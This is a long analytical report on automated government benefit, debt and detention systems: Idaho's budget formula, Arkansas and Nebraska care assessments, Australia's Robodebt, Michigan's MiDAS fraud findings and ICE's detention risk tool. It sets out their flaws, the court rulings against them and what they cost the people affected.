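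### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho gave each adult with a developmental disability a yearly budget in dollars. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described the process in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). An assessor working for a contractor visited the person and usually a guardian or relative, ticked boxes on a six-page form, and copied the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a subtotal of $30,167.94 before the other answers.

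The formula set a maximum budget. The person drew up a plan of services that had to fit within it, and a state care manager reviewed the plan. If the person appealed the care manager's decision, a hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget.

Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm, saw his budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. When people asked how the state had reached the new figures, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claim was odd for a public agency, which had built the tool itself and, according to Brown and colleagues, kept it in an Excel spreadsheet.

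A private company made a second claim of secrecy. The budget also depended on scores from a questionnaire, the *Scales of Independent Behavior*, and its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared losing sales if people copied it and feared that they would prepare their answers. The state let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. (Houston teachers and a Wisconsin defendant met similar secrecy over their scores.)

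The lawsuit, which the state's branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought in 2012, opened up the data behind the formula. Idaho had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly erroneous. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others had incomplete payment totals or unbelievable values, including a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733, because the rest lacked crucial assessment data. So the formula rested on 21% of the original records. (The court wrote that 66% of the original sample went unused, but that figure fits only if the counting starts after the first 1,300 had gone.)

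The state replied that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. Whatever its size, though, the sample also had to resemble the missing records, and the state's own analyst had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented because record-keeping there had changed. The court added that so many known errors were a sign of others that nobody had found.

Nor did Idaho check how well the tool worked once it was running. Officials knew that it needed recalibrating every year and had not done so. They estimated that it gave between 10% and 15% of people too little, which means several hundred in a programme of about 3,600, but they had never counted them. (A manager testified that the department had meant to test the tool regularly and had stopped on legal advice while the lawsuit was going on.)

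Idaho had once let people ask for a human to reconsider the tool's figure, but it had since abolished this review. Of the budgets reconsidered, 62% went up. The people who asked presumably had the worst budgets, so this is not an error rate for the whole programme, but it does suggest that the reviews corrected many mistakes.

An informal review by one of two programme managers replaced it. The manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the statute nor any regulation defined. One of the managers testified that she relied on her own judgement, and people whose requests failed did not learn why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them argue their case. So at the last stage managers again used individual discretion, which a formula is supposed to remove, and they had no written standard to follow.

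Judge Lynn Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, and that this violated due process. The Arkansas courts never went that far. He also applied the *Mathews* balancing test to the appeals. The participants had a great deal to lose, the risk of error was high, and written standards would cost little and might even save money by shortening hearings. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to:

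- define "health and safety" and the evidence it required;
- let people use the relevant parts of the questionnaire in an appeal, if necessary under a court order protecting the publisher;
- secure a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut;
- improve the tool and test it regularly.

The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he did not say how to do it and told the parties to work it out together.

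Suing as a class helped the plaintiffs. The judge awarded their lawyers $400,234 in fees for four years' work, including their investigation of the tool. That is many times one person's yearly budget but only about $111 per participant, which supports Citron's point about the cost of decoding software.

### The case for a formula

The states had real reasons to want a formula. Arkansas officials said that nurses' discretion invited favouritism and arbitrary differences, and a spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective". The case of the Dutch official who refused a student for arriving by car suggests this worry is reasonable, although Arkansas recipients complained that the state had shown no evidence of such bias among its nurses. Budgets are also limited while needs grow as the population ages, and a formula lets a state divide what it has in proportion to measured need.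 Fries accepts that everybody might deserve more care, but argues that his method, which studies support, lets officials do what they can with the resources they have.

However, a formula can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man needs 44 hours of care a week. One nurse gives him 40 and another gives him 48, while a formula gives him 32 every time. Each nurse is off by 4 hours and the formula by 12. The nurses' mistakes may also even out over the years as different nurses visit, but a formula that leaves out his illness makes the same mistake at every assessment. Income averaging in Australia's welfare-debt scheme was consistent in this way too. Landau and colleagues recommend that government systems be able to reproduce a decision from the same inputs. This is a sensible minimum, but the faulty Arkansas software would presumably have met it.

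Even the formulas' consistency is weaker than it looks, because people still supply the answers. De Liban says he found wildly different scores for the same people in the same condition, though Fries says studies suggest this rarely happens. In Idaho, assessors copied questionnaire scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets and added them up, and the court noted that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The algorithms that states use to decide who qualifies for home care in the first place also differ. Upturn's *Calculated Need* finds that they include different questions and give the answers different weights.

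Idaho also argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The court answered that "averages do not negate specifics". A surplus in one person's budget doesn't help someone else who can't pay for an aide.

Cost control is a legitimate aim, but a formula cannot determine how much a state should spend. Fries's method sets the proportions of care between tiers, so one tier might get two or three times as much as another, and the state decides the actual number of hours. Vincent Mor, a health-policy professor and interRAI member, says the amount is as much a political matter as an administrative one. Voters could have argued about the cuts if legislators had openly reduced everyone's hours, but a cut that comes out of an assessment looks like a finding about the person's needs.

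Fries says he advises states to protect existing recipients or change their hours gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results, but that Arkansas officials didn't listen. The state could have had the software suggest a number and let the nurse override it. That would have brought back some of the variation between nurses, and some nurses might just have accepted the number. But a nurse could at least have questioned an 11-hour cut for a bedridden woman on a feeding tube.

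### Who answered, and what came next

In Arkansas, the designer explained the formula, the vendor admitted one coding error, and the state had to deal with the consequences. Officials discussed by email whether people who had not appealed had given up any claim to the care they had missed, until one wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do". The state also owed Jacobs's legal fees. She had died by the time the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas considered the fees in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* in July 2017, so the court dealt with her estate.

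De Liban now runs TechTonic Justice, an advocacy group. Its account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, covers the replacement system that Arkansas used from 2019. The new system was technically simpler, but it found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care immediately, before they could appeal, which *Goldberg* forbids. The group says it had warned the state more than 20 times. This account comes from the state's opponents, but the complaint is specific and concerns procedure more than mathematics.

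The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the state's past and future budget formulas, along with the software and data behind them. Idaho later considered another tool, the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual, and asked the court for permission to enforce that policy. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused in 2023. The ACLU of Idaho quotes her conclusion that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, even during appeals, "defies logic". Idaho could release the manual or choose another tool.

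InterRAI's tools have spread to Nebraska, which first used them in 2021 for elderly and disabled people, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). In 2025 the state extended them to people with developmental disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that nearly 600 people had their funding cut. One of them, Doug, had been in the "high" tier for 20 years, with one-to-one care at his day programme. Over the same period, 717 more people gained access to services as the state worked through a decades-old waiting list. The argument from cost is strongest if money saved on people like Doug paid for others who had been getting nothing. An assessment cannot show whether it did, or whether that would be fair to Doug.

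KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that almost 900 Nebraskans had had their funding reduced by September 2026, and that Ohio and Indiana were introducing the tool. In August, disabled people, their families and four state lawmakers had asked Governor Pillen to halt the cuts pending a review, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*. One resident, Nicholas Bessey, has sued. The organisations backing the case say in the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* that he wants the court to stop the state from using its current process until it complies with state law and due process.

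## Welfare debts raised by computer in Australia and Michigan

The Australian government and the US state of Michigan used software to review benefits they had already paid and demand money back, whereas the formulas in Arkansas and Idaho set the help people would get in future. Both governments compared benefit records with wage records and used an average where the wage records lacked detail. People then had to show that the average was wrong, often years later and sometimes without knowing that anyone had accused them. Australia treated the difference as a debt, while Michigan treated it as fraud and added a penalty of up to four times the amount.

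### The work that Australia stopped doing

Australians on working-age benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit depended on that fortnight's income. Employers separately reported wages to the Australian Taxation Office. Centrelink, the government's benefits service, had compared the two sets of figures for years before the scheme Australians came to call Robodebt.

A mismatch used to start an investigation. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the department reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the greatest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to supply more specific payment records before the department decided whether to raise a debt. A Parliament of Australia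 committee report says that officers asked employers for the dates on which the person had earned the money. The tax data gave only a total for a longer period, often a whole year.

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under four official names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink. The online version dates from July 2016, when software took over parts of the process that compliance officers had done by hand, as described in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. (The Ombudsman investigates complaints about government agencies.) In outline, it worked like this:

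1. The system compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to Centrelink.
2. If the two differed, the person got a letter asking for an explanation online.
3. If the person didn't reply, accepted the tax figure, or gave details that failed to explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights under review.
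4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from the averaged income.
5. Centrelink claimed the difference as a debt. It could add a 10% penalty and take the money from a tax refund.

The tax figure, once a reason to investigate, became the main evidence of what someone had earned. The software replaced the officer who used to analyse the file, but it did not take over the officer's other task of getting the dates from the employer. That task passed to the person who had received the letter, who had no power to make an employer answer and might need payslips from a job that had ended years before.

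### How an average becomes a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office. The system divides that total by 26 and shows her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she reported no earnings.

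Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. An income of A$1,000 is A$850 over that limit and cuts the benefit by A$425. She was on benefits for 13 fortnights, so her calculated debt is 13 × A$425 = A$5,525, although she actually owes nothing. Both records were accurate, and the error came entirely from the division.

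The system didn't always divide by 26. It often averaged wages over the employment period the employer had indicated, according to a Royal Commission passage reproduced by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia. If the woman's employer had given the right dates, the system would have spread her wages over the 13 fortnights in which she worked and raised no debt. But correct dates would not have helped a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and had some busy fortnights and some without work.

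Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. For example, a man on benefits all year might earn A$300 every second fortnight and declare none of it. Under the same simplified rule, Centrelink would have overpaid him by A$75 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$975 in all. But his average is A$150 a fortnight, the most he can earn without losing any benefit, so the system would find no debt. The government therefore had reason to want the actual dates of earnings even if it cared only about recovering money.

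The debt calculations relied on the assumption that people earn steadily. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that this is unlikely to be true of people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. People who earn the same amount every fortnight of the year seldom need unemployment benefits, so the government applied the assumption to the people for whom it was least likely to be true.

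A large gap between two records is still a sensible reason to look at a file, and a government is entitled to recover money it paid by mistake. Averaging also predated the scheme, as the minister who initiated it later stressed. The scheme went wrong by treating the average as proof when nobody had contradicted it.

### One debt in court, and hundreds of thousands outside

Deanna Amato's test case was decided on that point. Centrelink claimed A$2,754 from her, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). It wrote to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't answer, and seized her tax refund before she knew about any debt. In November 2019 the government conceded, and Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Their central finding, quoted in the Canberra Times, was that Centrelink had spread Amato's income for the 2012 financial year over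 26 fortnights with "no probative material" to support the assumption that she had earned it evenly. The penalty and the seizure of her refund were also unlawful.

On this reasoning, her silence could not make up for the missing evidence. An agency needs some evidence of a debt before it asks someone to rebut it, and sending a letter to the wrong address does not provide any.

The same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Public criticism was already heavy at the end of 2016, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the practice continued for nearly three more years.

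By then the government had raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed more than two decades to review all 433,000. Speed was the scheme's attraction, but it also meant that one wrong assumption harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Some went without food, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed* links the scheme to a number of suicides.

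### Who answered in Australia

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 on how officials and ministers had set up the scheme and handled warnings about it. In a sealed chapter, it referred people for possible investigation by the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, professional bodies and the public service. It also made findings about Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), the Royal Commission alleged that he had misled Cabinet about the true nature of the measure and its unlawfulness. He rejects this allegation.

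The anti-corruption commission received six of the referrals and at first declined to investigate. In June 2024 it said an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence and "would not add value in the public interest", The New Daily (2024) reported. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and heard from more than 40 witnesses. It published its findings on 11 March 2026 (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

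According to the executive summary of the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four had not acted corruptly. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to the investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

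The finding about the Ombudsman matters for oversight because this outside investigator was examining the scheme in early 2017, when stopping it would have spared many people, and depended on officials for an honest account of it. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission found no corrupt conduct by Morrison and attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

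The government paid the compensation with taxpayers' money. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes it as interest for certain members of the class. SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious'* quotes the judge, Bernard Murphy, as remarking that, given the choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. He was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful.

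He did not have the evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered. After that evidence came out, the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, along with A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026. Anyone who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the averaging stopped. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had tried to claim.

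### From mismatch to fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. State law defines fraud as an overpayment that a claimant caused by an *intentional* misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS inferred intent from a form but had no way of determining it, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* points out.

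A dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw) illustrates the process with a hypothetical claimant, Mary Doe, who draws benefits in January, finds a job, and earns US$1,300 in March. Her employer reports wages quarterly. The agency asked employers for a weekly breakdown, but if they didn't send one, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13 weeks. Doe therefore appears to have earned US$100 a week in January while claiming to be out of work. Australia also assumed that people earned their income evenly over time, but averaged it by fortnight instead of by week.

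MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It first asked whether she had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and the program ignored the answer "No". Then it asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers:

| Answer chosen | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money"; someone else reported for me; someone else filed my claim | Found fraud |
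| Had not yet been paid; reported net instead of gross pay; did not understand how to report; thought the employer had reported | Found an honest mistake and demanded repayment |
| "Other" | Took the case out of the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days (14 on paper) | Found fraud |

The list had no option for Doe's true answer, that she was out of work in January. It left out the most important defence, much as the Florida menu left out relatives who applied for a child. The form had a blank space for an explanation, but according to the dissent the program ignored anything written there unless she had also chosen "Other". MiDAS treated ticking "I needed the money" as a confession, even when the person was honest.

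When the US Department of Labor examined a set of Michigan fraud findings, most of the ones MiDAS had made automatically came from people not returning the form. People had good reasons for not returning it. MiDAS searched back six years, so many of them had long since stopped claiming benefits. The agency used old addresses and did not correct them when letters came back. People who had chosen paperless notices got a generic email telling them to check their account. The later notices gave a telephone number for questions, but auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls to it unanswered.

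After the fraud finding, the claimant had 30 days to appeal. MiDAS then sent a demand for payment, intercepted tax refunds and began garnishing wages, which required employers to send part of them to the state. The penalty was four times the overpayment for amounts of US$500 or more and usually twice the overpayment for smaller amounts, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, faced a claim for US$7,095 in benefits and US$28,380 in penalties. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy.

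Cahoo's case is more complicated than the typical account of MiDAS. It began when her former employer objected that she had quit, and a human examiner opened the fraud file. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but the fraud finding was based on her failure to return the questionnaire.

How often a person took part is in dispute. Staff could do every step except generate the questionnaire, but when they decided a case, they applied the same logic trees (chains of if/then rules) as MiDAS. In the case of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, the agency's witness testified that an examiner had found the fraud. But the log showed decisions made within seconds of one another between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. and labeled "batch", which indicates an automatic step, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. Mendyk later conceded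 that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake.

The agency had wanted staff to be less reluctant to find fraud. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that advised on the project, had urged it to change a culture in which staff hesitated because they thought the penalty was too harsh. Some of that hesitation may have been laxity, but an examiner who hesitates over whether a claimant lied or misread a form is weighing intent. The law required this, and the logic trees had no step for it.

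CSG had proposed a system that would recommend a decision for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it, so even this advisory system would have made overriding a recommendation harder than accepting it.

### What the 93% counts

The best-known statistic about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from an early state review whose results US Representative Sander Levin made public. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 automatic fraud findings, out of about 53,600 cases from October 2013 to early August 2015. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965. The 93% covers only the automatic findings reviewed by then, not all of the agency's fraud findings or all of its decisions on unemployment claims.

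In August 2017, the state finished a fuller review, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Review | Fraud findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Early review, automatic findings | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
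| Full review, computer flag followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the state overturned about 70% of the findings in the full review. In most of the reversals, according to the state, the claimant had received money without being entitled to it but had not meant to cheat. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unreturned questionnaire, whatever the claimant had done. The percentages therefore measure how often the state could not support an accusation of fraud, not how often the accused was blameless. For someone facing a fourfold penalty, though, the accusation of intent caused most of the harm.

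Human investigators did not reliably catch the machine's mistakes. The state overturned 44% of their findings (third row of the table), though these held up much better than the computer's. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, so the gap does not measure exactly what the investigators added. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim release from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, helps explain the investigators' errors. In 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, so staff had judged claimants on figures that already contained the error.

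During the review, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. It complained that it was often hard to persuade employers to provide these records, which would have cleared many of the people it had accused.

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. That November, the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had broken federal law, among other things by finding intent without any staff assessment and by relying on estimated wages. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. (Nevada's newer tool for unemployment appeals works on a different part of the process.)

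### Suing the state

In December 2014, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency told Grant Bauserman that he had concealed information and owed US$19,910. He protested online within the deadline. The state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later the agency reviewed what he had submitted, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money.

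He and others sued the agency itself for violating their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. The agency replied that nobody could claim damages for such a violation and that unemployment law already offered appeals. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court sided with the claimants, four to three. The majority held that the state must pay for violations of constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. It also held the state responsible for what its agents do, whether or not they were following official policy. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement, would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and concluded that it allowed no damages in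 this case. Either view would have left these claimants with little beyond their refunds.

The justices were deciding whether the claim could go ahead, and the case settled before the plaintiffs had to prove it. The Court of Claims gave final approval to the US$20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people were to share it. The state's own review had covered fraud allegations against 49,910 people. An earlier ruling explains much of the gap. It held that claimants had to act within six months of first losing money to the state, and many of them had spent that time unaware of their rights or trying to appeal.

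### Suing officials and vendors

Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs sued individual officials and the companies behind MiDAS in federal court. Federal civil-rights law lets people claim damages from individuals who violate their constitutional rights, but a defence called qualified immunity protects officials from paying unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Michigan court had not required Bauserman to meet this test. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, it also held that the state's general immunity from lawsuits is no defence to a constitutional claim.

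In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss the due-process claim because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS had stopped people's benefits without notice or a hearing. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had long forbidden that, and it mattered little that a computer had done it. But the trial judge then declined to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of some 67,000 people, which left only the claims of a handful of individuals. He reasoned that whether notice had reached a claimant depended on that person's address, email and habits, so the cases did not share a decisive common question.

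In 2023 the appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials, the agency's former director and its head of policy. By then the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had stopped collecting benefits before MiDAS accused them. They lost money only when the state collected it months or years later, after notices and a chance to appeal. *Goldberg* concerned aid that was still being paid, and the majority found no earlier case from which the officials could have known that these forms and appeals were inadequate. The judges still wrote that it made no sense to let a program find fraud when fraud depends on intent, and called the system "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

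The dissenting judge argued that the harm happened earlier, when the agency declared people guilty, disqualified them and fixed the sum they owed. On that view, the only process that counted was the questionnaire, and a jury should have decided whether it was good enough. This fits the claimants' experience better, because an appeal is of little use to someone who learns about the case from a credit report. The majority answered that nobody had produced evidence connecting these two officials to the way the agency delivered its letters, and federal law makes officials liable only for their own acts.

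That rule is reasonable for any one official, but it works badly when many people build a system together. One team had drafted the forms and another handled collections. The head of policy testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that his advice was not followed. *Bauserman* avoided the problem because the state is responsible for all of its agents, so a claimant does not have to identify which of them was at fault.

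The companies could not claim qualified immunity. FAST Enterprises had built and configured the software, though an agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG had recommended averaging wages when employers didn't respond, but also a clearer questionnaire, which the agency did not adopt. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* allowed the claims against both companies to go to trial. The judge reasoned that their work had helped bring about the wrongful findings and that the findings were foreseeable. When FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights, he quoted the appeals court: "MiDAS did not create itself." He also rejected FAST's argument that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, because Michigan law had already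 required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

The companies settled before a jury heard the case, paying the four plaintiffs US$180,000 and denying responsibility, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That is more per person than the average in *Bauserman*, but less than 1% of what the state paid in total. The settlement left open how much a vendor owes when it writes an agency's unlawful rules into code.

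## US immigration detention software that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people the government wants to deport. Its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) software recommended whether to detain or release each person, and a supervisor decided. This was a smaller role than software had in Michigan, where it could find someone guilty of fraud without an official looking at the case. In June 2017, ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations. Supervisors could still legally release people, but the tool could no longer recommend it. This is an unusually clear case of preclusion (a design that removes an option people used to have). ICE's New York office had been releasing or offering bond to nearly half of the people rated low risk. Afterwards it did so for fewer than one in 25, though the software was only part of the reason.

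### How the assessment works

The law requires ICE to detain some people while their deportation cases are pending, including those with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain others, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them on conditions without a bond. A federal regulation allows officers to release only people who show that they are not dangerous and will probably attend their hearings. The rules therefore favored detention before ICE had any software, but they still required a decision about each person.

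Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how ICE used the RCA to make that decision, normally within 48 hours of an arrest:

1. An officer interviews the person and records any "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy, serious mental illness or being someone's only carer.
2. The software checks immigration and criminal records for grounds that make detention mandatory.
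3. It scores the danger to the public from the number, severity and recency of the person's offences.
4. It scores the risk of flight. At first this depended mostly on interview answers about family, length of residence, a stable address, permission to work and having a lawyer.
5. It converts each score to low, medium or high and looks up the recommendation for that combination.
6. The officer agrees or disagrees, giving reasons for any disagreement, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

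The people being scored could not check the method. ICE introduced the tool nationally in January 2013, but the scoring rules were not public until Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

### From four recommendations to two

ICE could change the points for each answer, the severity of each offence, the thresholds for low, medium and high risk, and the recommendation attached to each combination. It had made three major sets of changes by mid-2017.

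| Date | Main change | Possible recommendations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | National launch | Release; detain with bond; detain without bond; supervisor to decide |
| Around the start of 2014 | New scoring, to reduce disagreement with supervisors | The same four |
| February 2015 | Bond removed; recent arrival treated as a flight risk | Release; detain without bond; supervisor to decide |
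| June 2017 | Release removed | Detain without bond; supervisor to decide |

ICE made the first set of changes because it measured the tool's success by how often staff overrode it. According to Boing Boing (2018), a government review found that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in the first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes. The override rate can fall because the tool improves or because the agency changes it to recommend whatever its staff already prefer, and Koulish and Evans argue that the second happened. Supervisors overrode low-risk recommendations more often than high-risk ones, so ICE changed the scoring until the same history produced a higher risk score.

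The 2015 changes followed the Obama administration's announcement that it would focus on deporting "felons, not families". Drug possession, previously a low-severity offence, now produced a medium danger rating. The date of entry largely replaced community ties as the measure of flight risk, and the software could no longer recommend release for unauthorised immigrants who had arrived after 1 January 2014. This rested on the assumption that recent arrivals are likely to disappear. Newcomers probably have weaker ties on average, but the rule also applied to those who had a lawyer and relatives to live with.

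In a statement quoted in Quartz's *US border agents hacked their "risk assessment" system to recommend detention*, ICE said it made the 2017 change to "better align" its processes with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement. The tool could still refer a case to a supervisor, so some headlines' claim that it recommended detention every time was not literally true. Vice reported that ICE also said in 2018 that the tool could make recommendations about bond, but Koulish and Evans found none in the New York records after February 2015.

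### Low-risk people in New York

The best-known figures come from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against ICE's New York office. David Hausman, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, analysed ICE records that the New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained under freedom-of-information law. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) reproduces Hausman's results for people the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk.

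| Final decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 (874 cases) | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 (322 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detention without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

A change in who was arrested can't easily explain this drop, since both columns cover only people with low ratings. In 2015, ICE also made low ratings harder to get, so the people in the second column were, if anything, probably safer to release.

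The first column, however, averages over a period in which detention was already rising. Koulish and Evans calculate that ICE detained 35% of these low-risk people without bond in 2014 and about two-thirds after the February 2015 changes. Of all the people in New York whom ICE was free to release, regardless of rating, it detained 60% without bond in 2014, 92% in 2015 and 94% in 2016. Most of the overall increase therefore came before Trump took office and before ICE removed the release recommendation.

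The bond records are better evidence that the software affected decisions. In 2014, the New York office set bond for 559 people, 14% of those it could have released. The tool stopped recommending bond in February 2015, and the office set bond for 45 people that year and for one person out of 1,525 in 2016. The law had not changed, and supervisors could still set bond. ICE's enforcement priorities changed at the same time, so the software may not explain the whole drop, but a shift in priorities would hardly have reduced bonds to one a year unless supervisors had almost stopped considering them.

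Supervisors began rejecting more of the tool's release recommendations before ICE removed that option. In February 2017, the Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to enforce the law against all immigration violators, whatever their risk. Between then and May, the share of recommendations that supervisors overrode for people rated a low danger rose from about 15% to almost 40%, as they detained people the tool had recommended releasing. ICE removed the release recommendation in June, and the overrides dropped quickly.

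So the June 2017 change mostly wrote into the software what supervisors were already doing, though it probably also had an effect of its own. Before the change, an officer who wanted to detain a low-risk person had to override the software's recommendation to release and give reasons. Afterwards, the software no longer recommended release, and ICE no longer recorded such detentions as overrides.

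### What the court required

The plaintiffs argued that the New York office had a "No-Release Policy". ICE denied that the policy existed, and did not defend such a policy as lawful. It said that a supervisor made an individual decision in every case after using the tool.

Judge Alvin Hellerstein looked at outcomes instead of the formal sign-off. Under the statute, ICE "may" detain or release people, and the Supreme Court had read similar wording in immigration law as requiring some individual assessment. ICE's regulation also called for a judgement about each person's danger and likelihood of attending hearings, and agencies must follow their own regulations. An office that released almost nobody was probably not making those judgements. ICE pointed out that most people it arrested in 2019 had convictions or pending charges, but it did not claim that this share had jumped around 2017. The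 judge concluded that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows".

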